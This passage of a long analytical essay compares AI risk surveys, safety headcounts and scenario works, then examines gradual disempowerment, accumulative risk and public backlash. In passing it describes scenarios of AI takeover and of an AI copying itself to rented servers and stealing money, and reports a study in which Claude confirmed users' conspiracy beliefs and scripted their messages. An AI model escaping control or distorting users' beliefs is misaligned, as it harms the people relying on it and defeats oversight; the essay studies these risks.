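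*AI 2027* is also a counterexample to part of the finding, since it tracks chips and computing power closely. The criticism applies better to how it treats institutions. A new search that included reports and forum posts would be a fairer test of the community.

### What researchers thought likely in 2020

An older survey shows how the community itself weighed different futures. In August 2020 its organisers wrote to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability that it had happened in each of five ways:

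- *Superintelligence*: a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, as in Bostrom's book.
- *Influence-seeking systems*: the second failure in Christiano's post, in which many AIs that developers accidentally trained to seek influence fail catastrophically.
- *Easy-to-measure goals*: the first failure in the post, which here means that humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
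- *War*: developments in AI make a war between humans worse, and the war causes the catastrophe.
- *Misuse*: one or more actors intentionally use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside such a war.

Only the scenario about easy-to-measure goals is clearly slow. Influence-seeking systems could spread gradually, but the failure is sudden. The war and misuse scenarios are defined by who is to blame and could be fast or slow.

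The median estimate for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other scenarios" it was 20%. These are shares of the catastrophes, so they are much larger than the probabilities of the events themselves. A researcher who put the chance of any AI catastrophe at 20%, and gave the slow scenario a tenth of that, would give it a 2% chance of happening. Respondents also disagreed widely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, yet 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the scenarios. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

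The organisers pointed out that the superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, although its median was about the same. Researchers took several futures about equally seriously but had worked out only one in detail, which is a case of thin treatment. The "other scenarios" had the highest median, and most of the ones respondents described had no public write-up. The community was already moving away from superintelligence, its original story, as 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for that scenario since their first year in the field.

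The organisers asked people not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. This may have inflated the figures for little-studied futures, because the estimates came from people who had taken an interest in them and may rate them higher than their colleagues would. The survey is also more than six years old, and its options did not include ordinary lock-in.

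### What safety leaders wanted in 2026

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety polled attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. This figure combines sudden and slow futures, and respondents understood "disempowerment" differently. One would not count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if present-day humans were gone. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

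The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). This is close to asking which problems are neglected, in the sense of getting too little work, because it concerns the value of additional effort.

- AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more work on it.
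- "Better futures" work scored +0.51.
- Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. Respondents who expected artificial general intelligence by 2032 leaned towards more work on it, and those who expected it later leaned towards less.

Respondents could choose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations ranked highest.

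These leaders agreed with the critics that the community had its priorities somewhat wrong, but most of them wanted to correct a different gap. A small group using AI to seize a state is still a fast takeover, carried out by people instead of a misaligned machine. In some of the memos written for the summit, attendees came closer to the critics' concerns, arguing that concentrated power, lock-in and authoritarian entrenchment could matter as much as alignment and deserved far more attention. But they were still worried about what people might do with well-aligned, very powerful AI. None of the headline results concerned more modest problems, such as a welfare agency that can't leave its supplier.

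One critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and put memos about AI-enabled takeover on the reading list, so the poll results partly repeated what attendees had just read. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes soon decided which memos got prominence. The critic also found the question ambiguous. Some respondents may have wanted every area to grow, while others may have imagined dividing a fixed budget, where giving more to one area means taking from another. The second reading alone could explain the slightly negative score for misaligned AI.

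The two surveys can't show a trend because researchers estimated probabilities in 2020, while a different and more select group stated priorities in 2026.

### How many people work on AI safety

A September 2025 count estimated that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The person who made the count found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites.

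The technical list sorts organisations by their main type of research, which allows a rough breakdown. Groups that study the internal workings of models have about 120 full-time equivalents (FTEs), and groups that mainly evaluate models have 100. The "lock-in risk research" category contains one organisation, Formation Research, which has two FTEs, about 0.3% of the technical total. Two organisations with a total of eleven FTEs work on the alignment of several interacting AIs.

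There may be more than two people studying lock-in. The non-technical list, where most such work would belong, uses broad labels like "research" and "governance" that don't identify any particular future. A researcher's method doesn't show which future they have in mind either. An interpretability researcher, for example, may be trying to prevent a sudden takeover or to help courts check the systems that officials rely on.

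The figures are also approximate. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. Readers objected that the count leaves out academics who work on safety at organisations without a safety label, and one suggested looking more closely at Chinese research institutes. The count for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence may be too high, since a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people counted worked on the governance of transformative AI.

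Headcount is also a poor guide to which futures reach the public. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, is listed with five people. The European AI Office is listed with fifty, but it has produced nothing that readers would recognise as a competing scenario.

### Which risks appear on lists and in official reports

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) provides another measure of attention. It collects risks that other writers have named and sorts them into 24 subdomains. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, and the median framework covers only 8 subdomains. AI welfare appears in 3% of the frameworks, and risks from interacting AIs appear in 7%.

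The categories limit what this can reveal about the critics' three classes. Slow erosion fits fairly well under "loss of human agency and autonomy" and "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort". Ordinary lock-in has no subdomain, so a framework that discussed it would be coded under overreliance, governance failure or concentration of power, depending on the wording. The influence of countries outside the United States and China has no subdomain either, and is more a question of who acts than a type of risk.

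In a related project, the MIT AI Risk Initiative had a language model rate how well about 1,000 governance documents covered each risk subdomain. Security vulnerabilities, governance failure and lack of robustness came up most often. Power centralisation and the devaluation of human effort were among the five least covered. Most of the documents are American and federal, and many are only proposals, so the results are evidence about American lawmakers more than about the safety community. The model also tended to rate a risk as covered when a document merely used the language of governance.

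Experts rank one of those topics, power centralisation, much higher. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 specialists placed it among the five risks with the most severe expected harms over the next five years. They put its chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10% even if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective steps to reduce it. Loss of human agency did not make the top five. However, "catastrophic" here could mean $100 billion in damage, a far lower bar than existential catastrophe, and a five-year horizon understates any harm that builds up over decades.

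The table of contents of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives a cruder measure. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. Loss of control gets about eight pages, risks to human autonomy seven and effects on the labour market five. The last two are the topics closest to slow erosion, and together they get more space than loss of control. Cyberattacks get seven pages, as do biological and chemical risks. Neither lock-in nor concentration of power has its own heading.

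### Seven works compared

Existing counts don't record whether the scenarios themselves have the features that the critics find missing. A small comparison can at least show which of those features appear in *AI 2027*, *AI 2040*, Kulveit and co-authors' account of gradual disempowerment, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of AI risks that accumulate, and three sets of scenarios.

The most detailed of these sets is *The future of AI*, published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. It has five scenarios with two endings each. To choose the scenarios, the team defined nine yes-or-no factors, such as whether AI automates AI research and whether rivalry between the United States and China escalates. These factors allow 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about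 ten types.

This procedure shows that a future can be left out for reasons other than low probability. The Centre for Future Generations omitted worlds with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse. It said these were not unlikely, but that misuse mattered more to policymakers. It also considered public backlash, defined as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress. It left backlash out of its nine factors because it expected backlash to matter mainly by changing the chances of other factors, such as an international treaty.

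The second set comes from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD. It describes four paths for AI capabilities, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The third is the Foresight Institute's AI Pathways, which describes two futures up to 2035. In one, people build powerful but controllable "tool AI" with limited autonomy. The other, "d/acc", emphasises decentralised and defensive technology. The Future of Life Institute Podcast presented both as alternatives to the default race towards artificial general intelligence.

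The table below uses this report's own coding. "Fast" means decisive changes happen within a few years because AI speeds up AI research. A region has agency if its government, companies or public change the course of events. Opposition means protests or an organised movement. A dash marks a feature that was not coded. The five rows from "Plateau" to "Take-off" are the think tank's scenarios.

| Work or scenario | Speed | Main cause of harm | Regions with agency | Organised public opposition | Type of ending |
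|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Fast | Misaligned AI, hurried along by rivalry | US, China | Protests; public pressure helps decide one vote | Extinction, or control by a small committee |
| *AI 2040* | Slowed by treaty | Uncontrolled race, averted | US, China | – | Planned handover to AIs |
| Kulveit and co-authors | Slow | Institutions stop needing people | – | – | Permanent loss of influence |
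| Kasirzadeh | Slow, then sudden | Smaller harms that compound | – | – | Collapse |
| Plateau | Slow | Misuse of open models, in one ending | US, Europe | Protests in one ending | AI as an ordinary tool, or constant cybercrime |
| Big AI | Moderate | Corporate concentration | US, Europe | Protests in one ending, without result | Uneven growth, or dependence on five companies |
| Diplomacy | Fast, then restrained | An AI that escapes control | US, China, UK, EU | Yes, and it affects policy | Licensing treaty, or a pause that decays |
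| Arms race | Fast | Rivalry between states | US, China; EU in one ending | Protests, without result | War, or a truce between three blocs |
| Take-off | Fast | Self-improving AI | US, China | Protests after a near-disaster | Comfortable dependence, or AI takeover |
| Stalls, slows, continues, accelerates | All speeds | – | – | – | – |
| AI Pathways | Moderate | Race for general AI, avoided | – | – | Controllable tools, or decentralised defence |

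### Which features are common and which are rare

Futures in which progress slows are fairly common. They appear in Plateau, in two of the OECD paths and in the "Slow Burn" scenario of the British Government Office for Science. Bengio and colleagues also treat a slowdown or plateau before 2030 as plausible, alongside steady progress and dramatic acceleration. The safety community's two best-known scenarios, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, contain no plateau. In Plateau, capabilities level off by late 2026 for lack of data and investment. That did not happen, though progress could still slow later in the decade.

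Public opposition is also common. Protests break out in four of the think tank's five scenarios, and citizens' movements form in the fifth, Diplomacy, although the team left public backlash out of the nine factors. The protests rarely change the course of AI. In Arms race, demonstrators demand openness about secret military projects and get almost none. In Take-off, a failed terrorist attack with an engineered virus sets off protests, and governments respond with disease monitoring and controls on laboratories while AI development continues. The movements in Diplomacy have more effect. After an AI copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000, millions of people adopt some form of "AI-minimalism", and their movement begins to influence European policy.

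Ordinary lock-in is the main harm in only one of the ten endings, "Silicon blackmail", a branch of Big AI. Five American companies come to dominate cloud services, phones and office software. They use AI agents to run their own operations and expand into law and recruitment, and users find it increasingly hard to switch. By 2028, office workers across many industries use the companies' tools because they have no alternative. The companies then threaten to leave Europe unless it weakens its regulations. The European Commission refuses, the companies suspend their services, and European governments struggle to keep essential digital infrastructure running. The scenario involves no superintelligence and stops in late 2028, before showing whether Europe escapes its dependence on the companies.

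Kasirzadeh treats slow erosion as the central danger, as do Kulveit and co-authors. Elsewhere it tends to appear inside a fast scenario, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*. In Take-off, AI systems run whole organisations by 2030, and the people nominally in charge approve their recommendations. In the more hopeful ending, "The cognitive revolution", these systems manage public debate and coordinate governments, while many people partly withdraw from civic life. People are richer, healthier and safer, but increasingly feel that they have no control. The think tank contrasts this ending with an outright AI takeover, but a critic worried about slow erosion could count both as catastrophes.

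The choice of regions reflects who wrote the scenarios. A European think tank gave Europe a part in most of its stories, such as a company that competes with American ones or inspectors who monitor a truce between the superpowers. India appears in Arms race, where it and Britain try to get the United States and China to negotiate, but the United States refuses China's terms. No African or Latin American government changes the outcome in any of the ten endings, and in *AI 2027* those regions are only observers.

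Seven works are too few to show how common any of these features is in general. Two of them were included because they are about slow processes, so the proportion of slow futures in the table doesn't show how common such futures are elsewhere. The finding that no African or Latin American government has agency is based on only two works, *AI 2027* and the think tank's set. Even if half of all published scenario works gave such a government real influence, there would be a one-in-four chance that two works picked at random both lacked one, and these two were not picked at random.

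Some of the same people also influenced more than one of these works, so agreement between the works is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The Centre for Future Generations thanks Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both worked on *AI 2027*, for advice or comments. It also acknowledges contributions from Hobbs and Docherty and drew on an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo. Several of the writers work for governments or policy institutes rather than in the safety community itself, so a future that appears in their scenarios could still be missing from the community's own.

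Only one reader coded the scenarios, so there is no measure of agreement. A second reader would probably change some cells, especially for endings that one person calls comfortable and another calls disempowered. For a more reliable count, two people would separately code every scenario published over a fixed period and weight the results by readership. Without the weighting, one branch of a think tank's study would count as much as *AI 2027*.

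## The case for studying slow erosion of human influence

Two of the seven works compared above treat slow erosion as the main danger. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the fuller of the two, argues that people could permanently lose the ability to steer their societies even if AI improves steadily, no system plots against anyone, and every system does what its owner asked.

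### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" for institutions as well as machines. An economy or a state is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep it aligned partly by explicit means, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have implicit influence, because institutions can't function without people and so have to keep them fed, trained and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence may matter more. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

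Their example for the economy is a cup of coffee. Customers in rich countries can reliably buy one because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn money, and the customers have money mainly because they work too. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. Most demand therefore comes from what people want, and much of the supply comes from their work.

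States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues follow the social scientist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers towards more responsive institutions. A government that wanted a skilled workforce had to pay for schools, and in South Korea and Taiwan that spending helped turn autocracies into democracies after two generations. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey orders and a population that won't revolt.

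Culture has depended on people because ideas and customs could only spread from person to person. Many harmful beliefs spread anyway, but a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that dependence on people limited the harm these institutions did. They don't claim that any of them were kind, and they mention confiscation and genocide.

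### What happens when machines take over the work

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. AI may eventually compete for those tasks too. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers owe human workers a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions, but few comparable rules apply to AI. A company whose managers check every AI decision would be slower than a rival that skips those checks. People who expect machines to take over a profession also have less reason to train for it, which leaves employers more reliant on AI.

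As wages shrink, people lose power as customers and strikers. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today, thanks to investments or a basic income, but have less and less say in economic decisions. GDP would grow, so the usual statistics wouldn't show the change. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues also present a simplified model in which wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse before it is complete. If that model is right, rising wages are poor evidence that workers are safe.

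In culture, AI could come to write, recommend and even consume most of what circulates, so ideas could spread without benefiting any human community. An early, mostly harmless case is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Human culture might still flourish. Kulveit and colleagues compare this possibility to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but little influence over the states they live in.

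In government, AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would reduce the need for police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order. A state that could predict protests could break them up before they put pressure on it. Elections could continue while politicians increasingly relied on AI to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

### How one loss leads to another

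Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy institution would repair a failing one, for example that voters would make the state tax AI companies and share out the money. Their reason is that institutions can also corrupt one another. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence both legislation and public attitudes. AI companies could do the same, and favorable laws would bring them more profit to spend on influence.

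Repairing one system can also weaken people's influence over another. If the government supports people who have lost their wages, it prevents poverty but makes them dependent on a state that needs them less. If it regulates AI-made media to protect the public from manipulation, it gains power over what the public sees. Companies, governments and audiences are also all tempted to use AI because it is cheaper or better, so there may be no unaffected institution left to make the repairs.

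### A state that lives on AI profits

A government that relies on taxing people's wages and spending has a financial reason to look after its citizens. AI could remove most of that reason, even if everyone kept the right to vote. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's wages and spending, and 20% from company profits. If it lets schools and hospitals decay, and people's earnings and spending fall by 10%, its revenue drops by 8%, which would be hard to ignore. Now suppose that AI does most of the work, so that only 10% of revenue comes from people and the rest from AI profits. The same neglect would then reduce revenue by only 1%.

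Something similar may already happen in *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that untaxed citizens take less part in politics and that rulers can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. Ahmadov's statistical synthesis of earlier research, *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2013), found a sizeable negative association between oil and democracy worldwide, which varied considerably between regions and institutional settings. *Oil discoveries and democracy* compares resource-rich countries with estimates of how each would have developed without the oil. After discoveries peaked, the level of democracy averaged 8% below the estimate, though Gabon went through a period of political reform.

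Other researchers doubted that oil was responsible. Haber and Menaldo concluded in 2011 that oil wealth had no negative relationship with democracy once they accounted for lasting differences between countries. Lall reanalysed their work with a statistical method for handling missing data and found a negative relationship, but only for the period after the widespread nationalisations of the 1970s, which gave governments control of the oil income.

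That detail matters because private companies now collect most of the profits from AI. A state would resemble an oil monarchy only if it owned the AI companies or could tax them heavily without driving them abroad. If the companies could easily leave, they would gain leverage over the state. Citizens could lose influence in either case, but they would need different protections in each.

An 8% drop is also far from the end of democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so countries with strong institutions might cope with AI income too. But oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries, and an AI-run state might not. The oil research supports one step in the argument, that governments become less responsive when they don't need their citizens' taxes. It doesn't test what happens when they also don't need their citizens' work, or whether the loss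 of influence would be permanent.

### Why obedient AI might not be enough

Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each AI system with its developers or users would not prevent gradual disempowerment. For example, two rival insurers might each have a perfectly obedient AI. Each AI truthfully tells its owners that replacing the claims staff would cut costs, and that the rival will do it if they don't. Both companies replace their staff. Each AI did what its owners asked, though neither company wanted a society in which workers have no bargaining power.

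A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* disagreed, writing that *corrigibility* would solve exactly this problem. Researchers define the term differently, but a corrigible AI is roughly one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Corrigible AI would keep the loss reversible, since a law ordering both insurers to rehire people would still work. But it would give neither insurer a reason to rehire first, so people would still have to agree to reverse the loss.

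Obedient AI also leaves somebody in charge. If AI systems serve shareholders or presidents, a few people are more likely to end up with enormous power, a problem the safety leaders polled in February 2026 already wanted more work on. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI systems may work too fast and on too large a scale for their owners to oversee. They also cite an argument that owning capital doesn't guarantee lasting power, because England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution rich and still lost ground to entrepreneurs. But those aristocrats lost power to other people, so the case that most people could lose their influence is stronger than the case that everyone could.

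A public that has lost power to a few owners can try to break up their companies, but that remedy fails if nobody is in control. Kulveit and colleagues propose first measuring the loss of human influence, for instance by tracking AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They also suggest human oversight of critical decisions, higher taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because companies would have strong reasons to evade them. They write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

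The field has not ignored the argument. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists a version of the paper under the heading *Position*, its label for papers that argue for a point of view. Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures and possible end states, but the argument is not fully worked out. It has no dated sequence of events like the one in *AI 2027*, which makes it hard to say when shareholders or voters would lose the power to turn back.

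### How small harms could add up to collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. A *decisive* risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that kills everyone or does irreparable damage. An *accumulative* risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes a collapse. The two catastrophes could be equally bad.

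Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, which traces how a disturbance in one part of a system affects the others. The failure of one power station can overload the next, and a small trading error can set off a chain of automated responses in financial markets. Each fault does more damage if earlier ones have used up the system's reserves, and past a certain threshold the system collapses under a shock it would once have absorbed.

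Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, with separate technologies and financial systems. Fake media have destroyed much of the public's trust, and hackers can enter homes and infrastructure through connected devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets, and riots follow. Disinformation hinders relief efforts, errors in AI systems spread to hospitals and communications, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

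Connections between essential systems can make total failure far more likely, even if no single system becomes less reliable on its own. Suppose five systems each have a 2% chance of failing in a given year. If they are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same year is 0.02<sup>5</sup>, or about 3 in a billion. But suppose that once one has failed, each of the other four has a 50% chance of following. The chance that at least one fails by itself is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 9.6%, and the chance that the other four then follow is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or 6.25%. The chance of total failure is then about 0.6%, nearly two million times higher than if the systems were independent. These percentages are made up, and nobody has good estimates for the real ones.

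Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The least supported part of her account is the step from a terrible decade to permanent collapse. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but weaker evidence that societies can't recover, because they mostly did.

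The two accounts of slow harm also end differently. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, a hospital in 2040 has no electricity, its records are corrupt and nobody can get it running again. In the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the same hospital may treat patients better than any hospital today, but patients, doctors and parliament no longer have a real say in whom it treats or what it costs. Kasirzadeh would see frequent breakdowns as a warning sign, while Kulveit and colleagues would worry about a society in which everything works well but nobody can change it. Backup generators and staff who can work without AI would help in both cases. Making AI more reliable could reduce the danger of collapse but increase the danger of disempowerment by encouraging institutions to depend on it.

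### Signs of erosion in 2026

Until recently, the evidence for slow erosion came mostly from history and economic theory. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) studied how people actually use an AI assistant, analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic at the time, and the other two also co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment.

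Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill doesn't count in itself, so someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is no less empowered. Since the team could rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out largely irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-point scale from none to severe.

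| What they measured | How often it occurred |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% of conversations |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% for each |
| Signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had actually acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
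| Moderate or severe potential, healthcare and wellness | About 5% |
| Moderate or severe potential, software development | Below 1% |

Conversations with severe potential to distort a user's beliefs are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. In some severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that they were the target of an elaborate conspiracy. In others, it wrote a user's romantic messages word for word and told them when to send them. Some users later regretted sending such messages and told Claude "it wasn't me".

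Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. If that holds more widely, companies that train assistants on immediate approval will tend to reward the behaviour that makes these conversations disempowering. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this sort of incentive because no one has to intend the result.

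More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one step of a human's, but the scale has only four steps, so "moderate" and "severe" count as a match. The reported rates of actual harm are probably too low, because users may have had regrets that they didn't express in the transcripts.

The larger gap in the argument is the step from a person's private decisions to a society's institutions. Someone can let Claude write a break-up message and still vote, strike and sit on a jury. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and that if the people in those teams defer too much to the AI, more and more important work will reflect values that nobody chose. Their data don't test this, but researchers could do so by following officials or managers over several years and recording how often they overrule an AI's advice.

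*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) studies institutions directly, but through theory and simulation. Policy myopia is the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting slower and larger problems. Sahoo expects this habit to worsen when AI systems select which information gets attention. Each crisis takes money and experts that a government needs for prevention. For example, an economist who could forecast a systemic failure tires of constant interruptions and leaves. As officials lose the ability to plan, they hand more decisions to AI, whose objectives may still reflect the values of the year they were set.

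In Sahoo's simulation, the human capacity to govern falls below the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Common safeguards, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions, delay this to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent it. These figures depend on the relationships Sahoo built into the model, in which lost capacity leads to more delegation, which causes further loss. A model in which a scandal led parliament to hire more experts could end differently. Sahoo proposes breaking the cycle deliberately, by protecting budgets for prevention and requiring officials to make some decisions themselves instead of handing them to AI, even if this is slower.

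### Would people let it happen?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026) criticises both accounts mainly for leaving out scandals and angry parliaments. Jedlička agrees that slow futures deserve attention but objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the risk worse. They omit the opposite kind, which works like a thermostat switching the heating off when a room gets too warm. In a society, that would mean job losses leading to protests, which lead to laws that slow the job losses. Jedlička argues that without this feedback, the accounts show societies sliding towards catastrophe as if people were onlookers.

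Jedlička adds several social mechanisms that could change the course of events:

- *Interpretation*. People respond to what they believe about AI, which may differ from what it does. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers withdraw their money. If voters blame AI for layoffs that had another cause, the political effect is the same.
- *Mobilisation*. Shared grievances can turn into organised action, as when English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. People whose income depends on AI would probably organise on the other side.
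- *Uneven diffusion*. Laws, welfare systems and politics differ between countries, so AI will spread at different speeds. Jedlička thinks that the European Union's labour protections might soften the shock of lost jobs, and that China's government could control the technology more tightly.
- *Reactance*. People who feel that something threatens a freedom they value often try to get it back. An AI that acts as a constant carer or adviser could provoke this response in some users, while others become attached to it.

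Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a break in the life of a society caused by the expectation of advanced AI, even if the technology hasn't arrived. The reaction must be strong enough to change how companies develop AI or how governments regulate it, so ordinary protest doesn't qualify. A prediction of superintelligence could then defeat itself by frightening people into preventing it.

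Both accounts include some opposition, so the charge that they have none is too strong. In Kasirzadeh's analysis, citizens resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it, and democratic institutions get weaker. Her scenario also has protests and riots, and her diagram of accumulating risk allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice the process and stop it, and they discuss strikes, regulation and revolution. But neither account includes a detailed case in which opposition succeeds, and this omission makes the decline look smoother than history suggests.

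Jedlička concludes that the gradual scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described. This is probably right, as it is for any detailed scenario, but it is weaker evidence about whether people will lose their influence. A failed uprising could give a government an excuse to automate its police, and a war over AI could lead several governments to put it in charge of their armies. Each extra route makes any particular story less probable but leaves the total risk the same or higher. Jedlička accepts that such conflicts have indeterminate outcomes and that suppressing a revolt could strengthen the existing order. A society might also follow the gradual path for years before unrest breaks out.

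### Public opposition in the United States

Opinion polls give some idea of whether people would remain passive. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centres had become a prominent issue in major races before the midterm elections, and that even leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared it would give China an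 advantage.

These results count against any scenario in which the public fails to notice. They also fit Jedlička's view that expectations matter, because people are worried about losing control of AI before it has happened. But answering a poll requires no sacrifice, and this one didn't ask what people would give up for slower progress. Mobilisation also needs organisations that can turn worry into law. The poll is less encouraging on this point, since 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. Nothing in the poll amounts to a social singularity, which would require AI companies or governments to change course. A single American poll also can't test the idea of uneven diffusion.

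People can want AI under human control and still depend on it in the way Kulveit and colleagues fear. The same poll found a small sign of this dependence. One in five adults had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and one in ten had used it, or planned to, to decide whom to vote for.

Opposition could restore people's influence or only delay its loss, depending on what it wins. A slower rollout would give people more time without changing the direction of change. A generous basic income might end the protests while making people more dependent on the state. To restore influence, a movement would have to win something that remains effective when nobody needs its members' labour, such as public ownership of part of the AI industry or a legal right to have a human decide one's case. It would also have to keep institutions from becoming so dependent on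 AI that no later government could reverse the change.

Timing also matters. American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on the use of AI had leverage because studios still needed their scripts. The same strike would achieve little once AI could write the scripts. Competition between countries makes the problem harder. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up AI's economic benefits to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence. A backlash confined to Europe could therefore protect Europeans for a time but leave them weaker, unless it spread or led to an international agreement.

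Public backlash is neglected mainly in that it is treated thinly, since the protests in the scenarios compared above seldom change the course of AI. Jedlička's critique doesn't fill this gap, because it lists mechanisms without turning them into a procedure for writing scenarios. A useful next step would be a scenario in which a movement wins, one that specifies who organised it, which laws it passed and whether those laws still worked ten years later. The early years would matter most, because people can bargain only while employers and governments still need them, and a fast takeover could shorten that period.

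## The case for studying lock-in by ordinary institutions

Safety researchers have studied lock-in for years, but mostly a dramatic form in which advanced AI preserves a regime or a set of values for an extremely long time. Ordinary lock-in starts with smaller decisions that get harder to reverse every year, such as a ministry signing a contract or a court starting to treat a computer's output as reliable. A movement can win a new law and still fail if the institutions it wants to change can no longer work any other way.

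### How advanced AI could preserve a regime

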